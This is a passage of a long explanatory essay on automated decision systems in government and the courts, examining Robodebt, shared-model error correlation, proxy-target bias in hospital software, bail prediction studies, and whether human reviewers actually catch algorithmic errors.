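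In 2020 the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and it wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The wider budget package had been expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the robodebt scheme. The Australian Greens' web page *Robodebt* cites the Commission for a net cost of A$565 million rather than a saving. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the inquiry found at least three known suicides. It also reports that a further settlement of A$475 million brought repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people are to share that settlement, with payment due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

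Robodebt supports the premise about repetition about as strongly as a single case can. The appeals system found the error several times, but each appeal corrected one debt and left the rule in place. Once the government admitted the fault, it could identify the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them together, because they all shared the same error. If hundreds of officers had each made their own mistakes, no announcement could have undone them. A repeated error therefore does more damage while it lasts, but a good inspection can find it and a single decision can end it, which makes the case for oversight stronger than the size of the damage alone would.

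### Robodebt was not a prediction

Robodebt's software applied a fixed rule that was mostly division. It didn't learn from past cases or estimate probabilities, so it's fair to ask whether probabilistic systems deserve special attention.

Any rule that a computer applies to everybody will repeat its mistakes, whether or not it uses machine learning. A law that covered only machine learning would have missed Robodebt. The manual version of the scheme in 2015 also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when someone didn't respond, so the computer wasn't essential, but it lowered the cost of each extra letter.

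The averaging rule did share one weakness with probabilistic systems. It relied on a guess that each person earned the same amount every fortnight, and DHS treated that guess as a fact about the individual. A benefits office makes the same mistake when it refuses every claimant with a high fraud score.

The two kinds of system differ most in how an outsider can find their faults. The DSS lawyers spotted the problem with averaging from a description of the proposal, before DHS had sent any letters. Nobody could find a fraud model's faults just by reading the weight it gives to the age of a bank account. They would need records of whom it flagged and what turned out to be true. Both kinds of system therefore need a lawyer who can check them against the statute, but a probabilistic system also needs someone with data on outcomes. Checking outcomes usually has to wait until the system has been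 tried on real people, or at least on their old files.

### The same rejection everywhere

An error can also repeat across organisations. Suppose a well-qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject this applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and the same threshold, the chance is 20%. Each employer's accuracy is the same in both cases, and good applicants receive an average of two wrongful rejections. But with a shared model, all ten employers reject the same fifth of good applicants and make offers to the rest.

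Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses a model in which two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, each using either its own imperfect judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each firm can be better off choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both can end up with worse hires than if both had kept their own judgement. When firms share a ranking, the second to hire has to take the next name on a list that contains the same mistakes. If it makes its own assessment instead, it gets a fresh opinion on everyone who is left. The model shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is common, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would still be better for everyone.

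Bommasani, Creel, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked for this effect in data. They divided the rate at which every model failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. If two of the employers above used the same model, the ratio would be 0.2/0.04, or 5. On standard test datasets, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often than chance would produce. Results were mixed when models instead shared a large pre-trained base.

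More recent evidence suggests that buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The paper also tested models on screening CVs and simulated the effect on hiring. The harm is well established in theory and in tests, but nobody knows how many people it has shut out of work, because counting them would require matching the same applicants across employers who don't publish their rejections.

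### Spending in place of sickness

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated needs. Places are limited, so hospitals have bought software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put the patient forward for the programme.

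The software predicted cost well for both groups, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the threshold for automatic referral, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software didn't use race as an input. The gap arose because it predicted cost, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in large part because they had less access to care. As a result, patients who had struggled to get treatment could receive the same low scores as patients who needed little.

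The team then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically referred rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. After the researchers told the developer about their findings, the two worked together on a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The product is now a historical case, but it shows that accuracy testing can miss this kind of bias, because a developer who checked predicted costs against actual costs would have found very little wrong.

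*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats the choice of target as a question of validity, social scientists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026), a philosophical paper with no new data, describes the same step as "need becomes a predicted cost". Dana's benefits office made a similar substitution when it used caseworkers' past refusals as its record of fraud.

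It is harder to say how often this happens. Some targets are close to what the deployer cares about. A lender predicting repayment can check whether earlier borrowers repaid, although it learns nothing about the people it turned away. There is no such record for need, merit or dangerousness, so the developer has to pick something countable as a stand-in. People also use stand-ins, and a doctor may refer the patient who complains most, but a hundred doctors won't all use the same one. The product in the hospital study gave every patient's score the same slant.

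### How predictable is one person's life?

Even with the right target, the outcome may be hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) describes a test called the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study that had followed 4,242 American families from a child's birth, with almost 13,000 variables covering the years up to age nine. The organisers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They held back some of the age-15 results and scored the predictions against them.

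The measure was

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from guessing the average)

A perfect model would score 1, and a model no better than guessing the average for everybody would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average, a score of 0.2 reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) by about 11%, and a score of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the time of the birth and one an earlier measure of the outcome, did almost as well as the best machine-learning models.

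Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that we should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex models and large datasets. Some of the events that change a child's grades hadn't happened yet when data collection ended. More data or better methods might still improve the predictions.

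A weak prediction can still be useful for allocating scarce resources such as fraud checks, where a wrong flag may cause only a day's delay. The same accuracy would be a poor basis for taking a child from a family. The low scores are also for predictions of outcomes six years ahead, and short-range predictions, such as whether a patient will return to hospital this month, may be considerably easier.

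Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan take a stronger position in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, selected eight consequential systems, and tested each against a set of objections. These include predicting a stand-in for the outcome that matters, the limits of prediction, training data that doesn't match the people being judged, and the difficulty of contesting a result. Another objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, knowing that a defendant is likely to miss a court date doesn't show whether jail or a text-message reminder is the better response.

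Their objections applied to all eight, and redesign didn't easily remove them. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful. One reply is that most of these objections apply to people as well. A judge who sets bail also predicts the future from weak evidence, and somebody has to decide. This is a good reply to the view that prediction is illegitimate in itself, but a weaker one to the demand for evidence, because an agency that can't show its model beats the judge, or beats a simple rule, hasn't shown a reason to buy it.

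### Seeing and contesting the reasoning

Robodebt's debt notices contained no explanation of how DHS had calculated the debt. DHS left the compliance division's phone number off the first letters to push people online. Recipients had to prove what they had earned as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Those who managed to find their payslips could often get the debt corrected, but recipients were in a poor position to contest the reasoning behind it because they didn't know what it was.

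The gap between disputing a result and disputing the reasoning behind it is wider for a probabilistic system. A person can point out that the file has the wrong address, but it's much harder for a patient to argue that cost is the wrong target, even after learning that a score exists. Ji notes that research on recourse, the steps a person could take to reverse an unfavourable decision, usually starts after the target has been chosen.

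Agencies often don't disclose whether they use automated decision-making at all. In the Australian regulator's review of 23 agencies, only four disclosed that they used it and ten didn't mention it, IDM reports. The regulator also found that one agency's online portal calculated fees automatically, although its published statement ruled out AI without human oversight. The two may be compatible, since a fee calculator needn't be AI, but someone reading the statement probably wouldn't have guessed that the calculator existed.

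A newer Australian case shows that people can know about a system and object to it with little success. In November 2025 the government made a tool compulsory for deciding how much care funding an older person gets. Human assessors collect the information, and the tool turns it into a funding level that they cannot override. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, many people who sought reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower level of support. A Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned in November 2026 that Australia risked repeating Robodebt.

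The 834 requests are evidence against the premise in its strongest form. The people who made them could see that something had gone wrong, and their complaints helped bring the problem to public attention, which is how ordinary correction is supposed to work. The premise is more convincing when people never find out there was anything to contest. A job applicant filtered out by software, or a patient whose score fell just short of the cutoff for the care programme, would have no letter to appeal against.

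Human decisions can also be opaque. A caseworker can write "not credible" on a file without giving the claimant any reasons to dispute. If anything, a stored model is easier to examine than a caseworker's mind, provided the organisation allows it.

### Who answers for it?

Typically, a vendor built the system, an agency bought it and an official signed the decision, and each has a reason to blame the others. The hospital software is an example. The developer built it to predict cost, which it did, but hospitals used it to find patients in need, and doctors saw only the patients it selected. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a human to oversee the result can make matters worse, because vendors and agencies can then shift the blame to the employee at the end of the process.

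Responsibility for Robodebt was spread across government, even without a vendor. DHS ran the scheme, DSS was responsible for the law it broke, and ministers approved it based on a proposal that left out the legal problem. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system's rules met the legal requirements. DHS employees had contributed a good deal to his report. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman as proof that the scheme was legal.

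The Conversation's *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times* reports that the Public Service Commissioner's investigation into Robodebt eventually found 97 breaches of the public service's code of conduct by 12 current and former officials. The two most senior had already left and faced no penalty. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* reports that the National Anti-Corruption Commission then reinvestigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and heard from 39 witnesses, including 28 public servants and four employees of the consultancy PwC. An opinion article, On Line Opinion's *Australia's anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*, reports that the Anti-Corruption Commission judged two of the six corrupt and that no prosecution followed.

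So the claim that nobody is held accountable is too strong. Robodebt led to a public inquiry, findings against named officials, and a very large bill for taxpayers. But all of this came years after the debts, and it took investigators with legal powers to work out who had known what. Large organisations also divide responsibility for many decisions that involve no software, and this premise would support closer oversight of those too. Automation may add distance between the people who choose the rule or target and the people it affects, as when the DHS employees who designed the averaging process never had to phone Lee.

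### The case for the formula

The argument so far has compared automated systems with perfect decisions. The most serious objection is that they should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, who are usually tired and have many files to get through. Green, a critic of these systems, accepts that there is evidence of algorithms making policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but he also says that those in actual use tend to be full of errors.

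In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The rules did as well as the experts or better in almost every study. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experience didn't close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

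A formula has the advantage of giving the same answer to the same facts every time. Two doctors can disagree about the same file, and one doctor can judge it differently on different occasions. Meehl also saw the main exception to relying on a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But people see such exceptions too often, and overrule the formula for reasons that turn out not to matter.

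These studies support formulas tested against known outcomes, not software in general. They would not have justified DHS's decision to launch Robodebt's online system without properly evaluating its pilot. In most of the studies, people also agreed on what counted as a correct answer. The finding is still a problem for anyone who assumes that a human decision is the safe option. If a system would make fewer mistakes than the people it assists, delaying it for a year of review also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad system.

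Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) quantified this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home to await trial. The team trained a model on several hundred thousand cases from 2008 to 2013, using the defendant's record and current charge. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the model rated as the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, using the model's ranking to decide whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The team also estimated that these gains could come with smaller racial disparities.

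"Crime" in those two headline figures mainly means missing a court date, since New York law directed judges to consider only the risk of flight. So even this study's target needs explaining. But a 41.9% reduction in jailing would have kept thousands of people at home with their families, so it's hard to regard delay as harmless.

### What the jailed would have done

The bail estimate suffers from what statisticians call the selective labels problem, which affects almost all such comparisons. Court records show whether a released defendant came back to court, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have. Judges also see things that aren't in the data, such as whether the defendant's family came to court. If they jail people who look worse in person than on paper, a model trained on the defendants they released will underestimate how risky the jailed group was, and a simulation that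 releases some of that group will show better results than actually releasing them would. A benefits office has the same problem, because it never learns whether a claimant it refused would have been honest.

The bail researchers partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The model then picks ten more defendants to jail from the 90 whom the lenient judges released. That leaves 80 releases, the same number as the strict judges, and the records show what all 80 did because they were all actually released. If fewer of them missed court than among the strict judges' 80, the model's choices were better than the strict judges', which is what the researchers found.

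The comparison between judges only tests jailing more people. Even lenient judges' records contain no outcomes for defendants whom every judge jails. The headline figures involve releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the team had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar defendants who went free. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the model ranked defendants better than judges did, but the exact size of the gain is less certain. Judges may also have had other aims, such as keeping a defendant employed, so some of their apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. Finally, the simulation replaced the judge's choice with the model's, while in practice a judge would see the score and could ignore it.

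### Software as a witness

Someone could accept nearly all of the case for the formula and reply that, if people often decide badly, oversight should cover their decisions as well as the software. The records that software needs are a good way to find out how people have been deciding. Showing that judges were releasing half of the riskiest defendants required building a model to compare the judges with.

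Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on both the bail study and the hospital study, made this point in a 2019 newspaper article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. He compared the hospital study with an earlier experiment in which he and Marianne Bertrand tested employers for discrimination by sending them almost 5,000 invented CVs, with names that employers would probably read as Black or White. The White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. The experiment took months of covert effort, and nobody could then correct the employers. With the hospital software, the researchers ran statistics on existing records, traced the bias to the choice of target, and built a better version.

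But they could do it only because they had the scores, the data used to calculate them, and records of the patients' later health. Companies that sell hiring or tenant-screening software seldom give outsiders comparable information. The bias in such software may well be easier to fix than the bias in people, but only if someone is able to examine it first.

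## Does a human final decision-maker catch the errors?

Most policies on automated decisions rely on a person to correct the system's errors. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that describe how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, meaning those with no human involvement that could have changed the result. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that such policies assume people can oversee these systems effectively, and that policymakers had not checked this assumption.

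Courts and agencies have relied on the same assumption. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a reoffending score at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Allegheny County defended its scoring of child-protection calls by pointing out that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions".

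The power to overrule a system helps only if the reviewer catches the wrong outputs and leaves the correct ones alone. When a system is usually right, wrongly changing even a small share of its correct outputs can cancel out many good corrections.

### A reviewer who adds errors

Suppose an agency's system makes 10,000 recommendations to approve or refuse a claim, and 500 of them are wrong. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, which removes 150 errors. But the reviewer also overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 190 errors. The agency ends up with 540 wrong decisions, 40 more than if it had followed every recommendation.

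Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

Dividing both sides by *w* × *e* gives

*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

When 5% of recommendations are wrong, the right-hand side is 19. The reviewer in the example is only 15 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one, so the condition isn't met. With only two possible outcomes, the condition is met exactly when more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. Here 150 out of 340 are, or 44%.

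The condition gets harder to meet as the system gets better. The table shows the same reviewer with three systems, each making 10,000 recommendations.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |

Review works much better on a queue of fraud flags like the one in Dana's benefits office. In the earlier example, 4,900 of 6,500 flags were false positives. If the office treated each flag as a recommendation to refuse, this reviewer would save 1,470 honest claimants from refusal and let through 32 frauds. Because most of the flags are wrong, even a mediocre reviewer corrects far more errors than they introduce.

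The formula also counts all errors equally, which an agency may not want to do. Suppose that in the first example every correction prevents a wrongful refusal, every added error is an undeserved payment, and a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as an undeserved payment. If an undeserved payment counts as one unit of harm, the corrections prevent 600 units and the added errors cause 190, so the review is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors.

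Agencies can rarely do this calculation for their own staff, because it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. They usually know only how often staff disagree with the system, which is 3.4% in the first example. That figure would be the same whether every change was right or none were. Researchers therefore run experiments using old cases with known outcomes.

### Predicting who will miss court

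In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use a risk score, using records of defendants whom American courts had released before trial. The records showed who had later missed court or been arrested again. The researchers trained a model on each defendant's age, type of offence and criminal history, and it was about as accurate as tools used in real courts. They then recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would violate the terms of release. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate.

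The researchers paid participants according to the accuracy of each prediction, using the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 70% earns 0.91 if the defendant violates the terms and 0.51 if not. For false positives, the researchers used a threshold of 50%.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
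| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People predicted better with the score than without it, but still did worse on average than the score alone. Participants who saw the score gained about 59% of the improvement in reward that they would have got by copying it. On their own set of defendants, 23.7% did better than the score and 64.1% did worse. Participants also couldn't tell how accurate the score had been on the cases they saw, and those most confident in their own predictions tended to be the least accurate.

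The participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured the score's influence as the distance people moved towards it, divided by the distance they could have moved. If people without the score say 30% on average, the score is 50%, and people who see it say 42%, its influence is 12/20, or 0.6. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence averaged 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants. Participants went above the score in 30% of predictions for Black defendants and 22% for White defendants. In those cases they seem to have double-counted facts such as earlier arrests and convictions, which the model had already taken into account and which were more common among the Black defendants.

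These participants were not judges, and their answers had no effect on whether anyone went to jail. Apart from race and gender, everything in the profiles they saw was already in the model. A judge may hear from a lawyer that the defendant missed court last time because he was in hospital, and the argument for human review depends on facts like this. The experiment is good evidence that people can't improve a score by thinking harder about the same data, but much weaker evidence about people who know something the model doesn't.

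### Judges who see a score

Judges have other information, and studies of real courts show they often disagree with the score. Kentucky made risk assessments compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. The tool recommended release without a money payment for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released that way rose only to 35% before falling back towards its old level, according to a study by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson that Green and Chen cite.

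Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined racial disparities under the same Kentucky reform. The law made release without a money payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk and required judges to give a reason for overriding it. Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar White defendants. Judges in counties with larger White populations also responded more to the reform, which widened the racial gap across the state. Stevenson had found no effect on racial disparities, so the Kentucky evidence on this point is unsettled.

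Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, which introduced risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Part of the explanation was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who tended to have high scores because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending.

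Green cites both papers as evidence that judges tend to overrule algorithms in harmful ways. The evidence on race supports him. The Virginia result is more ambiguous, because judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, considering a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old. A judge who spares a young defendant with a high score may understand the risk and have another aim. Such an override is an error only if the sentence is meant solely to prevent reoffending. Researchers who study human review have to decide which decisions were right, and people reasonably disagree about that in sentencing.

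### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, though it did better than people alone, by 0.64. The shortfall against the better of the two occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. In tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, the average result was a gain, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

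Combining a person with the system produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the system, but worse results than the system alone when the system outperformed people. The reviewer arithmetic shows how adding a person can make results worse, since people who are less accurate than the system will often be wrong when they disagree with it.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The figures don't show this, because they compare the human and system together with the system alone, and this gap can widen while the decisions improve. In the table of three systems, the reviewer raises errors from 100 to 268 with the best system and cuts them from 1,000 to 880 with the worst, but the best system still produces the fewest errors after review. Wilson and colleagues argue more convincingly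 that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying what the person does or whether it has any effect.

The relevant comparison depends on the choice the agency faces. If officials are going to decide anyway, a score only has to help them decide better, and on average it does. If an agency adds a reviewer to make an automated system safer, the reviewer has to improve on the system, and in the decision tasks people usually didn't. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and systems have improved a great deal since then, so a reviewer now has to perform better to be useful.

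### Too much trust and too little

A reviewer can miss errors through automation bias, which psychologists divide into errors of commission and omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission by refusing Dana because the system flagged her, although her bank statements are in order. Paying a claimant with an obviously forged payslip because the system raised no flag would be an error of omission. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers believed the computer's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were.

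Barot (2024) reviews this research in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, written for the laboratory of the French data protection authority, CNIL. In one experiment she describes, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Overall, the recommendations barely affected the quality of their choices, and the system alone did better than the clinicians did with or without its recommendations. But when the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw it did worse than those who saw none.

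Another experiment in Barot's review suggests that the problem may not be specific to machines. Doctors made diagnoses using advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a person, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse whatever the label. Barot suggests that people may follow advice because they see it before they have formed a view, not because they defer to computers.

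People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In several forecasting tasks that Barot describes, participants who had seen a system make errors preferred a human forecast, even when the human's error rate was up to twice as high. Algorithm aversion could explain some of the needless changes in the reviewer arithmetic, although reviewers may also overturn correct recommendations through carelessness.

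Training an office against one of these tendencies may make the other worse. If managers warn caseworkers not to trust the system, the caseworkers may correct more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct results. A caseworker may agree with nearly every result because the system is very good or because they aren't really reviewing its output. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the output, and Green objects that disagreeing more often doesn't make people better at choosing when to disagree.

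### The hotline workers who ignored wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. When someone reports a concern about a child, a staff member decides whether the county should investigate. A screening tool scores the family's risk from 1 to 20 and shows the score to staff. For a time after its launch, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff unknowingly saw some wrong scores.

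In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens. The tool affected the workers' decisions, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval.

Unlike Green and Chen's participants, these workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, and many had years of experience with similar calls. If the tool showed a low score for a family with a long record of reports, a worker could see that something was odd.

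The study defines an error as a difference between the score on the screen and the score the tool should have shown. It doesn't show that the workers could tell which children would come to harm. The result also doesn't extend easily to tools that predict the wrong thing. When hospital software predicted cost instead of sickness, the scores were correct as predictions of cost, so a doctor looking at one patient would have had no obvious mistake to notice. People with access to good records can catch a faulty input, but finding a bias that affects every score usually requires comparing many cases.

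### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the cases that a risk model selected, and the result was a national scandal. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. From 2013, it gave each new application a risk score using a model trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory.

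According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the reviewing officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They therefore knew that a file had come from the high-risk queue, but not whether a missing invoice or a foreign passport had raised its score. With no specific suspicion to check, they could only search the file for anything wrong, and a complicated application often had something wrong with it.

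The authority applied the law so strictly that a family could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this practice until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

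The model didn't cause all of this. Many of the parents came under suspicion because investigators treated every customer of a childcare agency as a likely fraudster. The repayment rule would also have ruined families even if officials had selected them at random. But the case is a clear example of human reviewers having little ability to correct the system, because they couldn't see the feature that most needed challenging.

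The UK's benefits department also withholds information from its reviewers, but it does so to give them less reason to assume that a claimant has done something wrong. They can't tell which cases the model sent them. The Dutch officials knew that a case had been flagged as suspicious but not why, which may be the worst combination for a reviewer trying to be fair.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands, which found no evidence that people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whatever its source. This pattern didn't appear in the third, which used civil servants and took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers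 suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can change how people review cases, but an experiment run so soon after the government fell can't show how long the effect lasts.

### What a reviewer needs

Wagner et al. (2025) suggest several questions to ask about any reviewer, including what options they have, what data they can see, and whether they have enough time. Time is probably the easiest of these for an agency to control. Barot notes that people who must decide very quickly tend to follow the system's suggestion because this saves mental effort. Review can also take longer than the original job. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that caseworkers had to do extra work to repair processes that algorithms had disrupted, when they were already short of time and resources. It also describes a simple tool that improved outcomes,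 but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

Independent evidence seems to matter even more. The hotline workers who caught wrong scores could check the scores against their own records, while the participants in the court experiment had almost nothing beyond the model's inputs. An agency that automates data collection may remove the reviewer's best way to notice an error. For example, a caseworker who no longer phones claimants may not find out that a claimant's address has changed.

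A reviewer also needs real authority to disagree. Poland's public employment service used a profiling system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but Niklas (2019), in an article for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, partly because they lacked time and feared how supervisors would react. The low rate could also mean that the profiles were accurate, but if even 5% were wrong, clerks corrected at most a fifth of the errors.

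*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) is a mixed-methods study of frontline staff using the Polish system. She argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected the conditions in which they work. The study found that policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the system. If she is right, an agency can't get good review just by teaching its caseworkers about automation bias. Green also reports that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

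Policymakers often recommend explanations, but according to Green, several studies found that explanations didn't help people make better use of predictions. Some found that people trusted a recommendation more when it came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong. One study found that people who could see how a model worked were less able to detect its mistakes.

This seems to conflict with the Dutch case, where a lack of reasons was part of the problem. The conflict may arise because "explanation" has two meanings. In experiments, it is often a list of the features that raised or lowered a score, which can make the score look well founded without giving the reader anything to check. A specific claim about the file, such as "no proof of payment for March", would have helped a Dutch official more, because a phone call could confirm or refute it. The official would also have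 needed to know that nationality was an input to object to its use.

### Deciding before looking

One of the more promising changes is to have people record their own view before they see the system's. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this in a larger experiment. They asked 1,156 people to predict violations of pretrial release and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each participant judged 40 cases under one of six conditions. Some worked without a score, and others saw it as a plain number. In the remaining conditions, participants

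- found the score already filled in as the default answer;
- made their own prediction, then saw the score and predicted again;
- saw the score with a list of the features that had most affected it; or
- learned the actual outcome after each prediction.

People who made their own prediction first did best across the two tasks. Telling people the outcomes, which was meant as training, was the only change that didn't reliably improve on working without a score. This is discouraging for agencies that hope reviewers will learn from experience, since real reviewers get feedback much later, if at all.

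Recording a view before seeing the score improved accuracy, but in all the conditions people were still unable to judge how accurate the score was, and they didn't rely on it more when it was performing well. Racial bias in their use of the score also remained. The method takes longer because the reviewer has to consider the case twice, and it only works if the office's software hides the score until the reviewer has entered an answer.

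If caseworkers record their own view before seeing the recommendation, the agency can find out how often the system changes their minds and, by following up on outcomes, whether those changes are improvements. If the agency records only final decisions, it can't tell whether a caseworker who followed the recommendation agreed with it or just deferred to it.

### Who takes the blame

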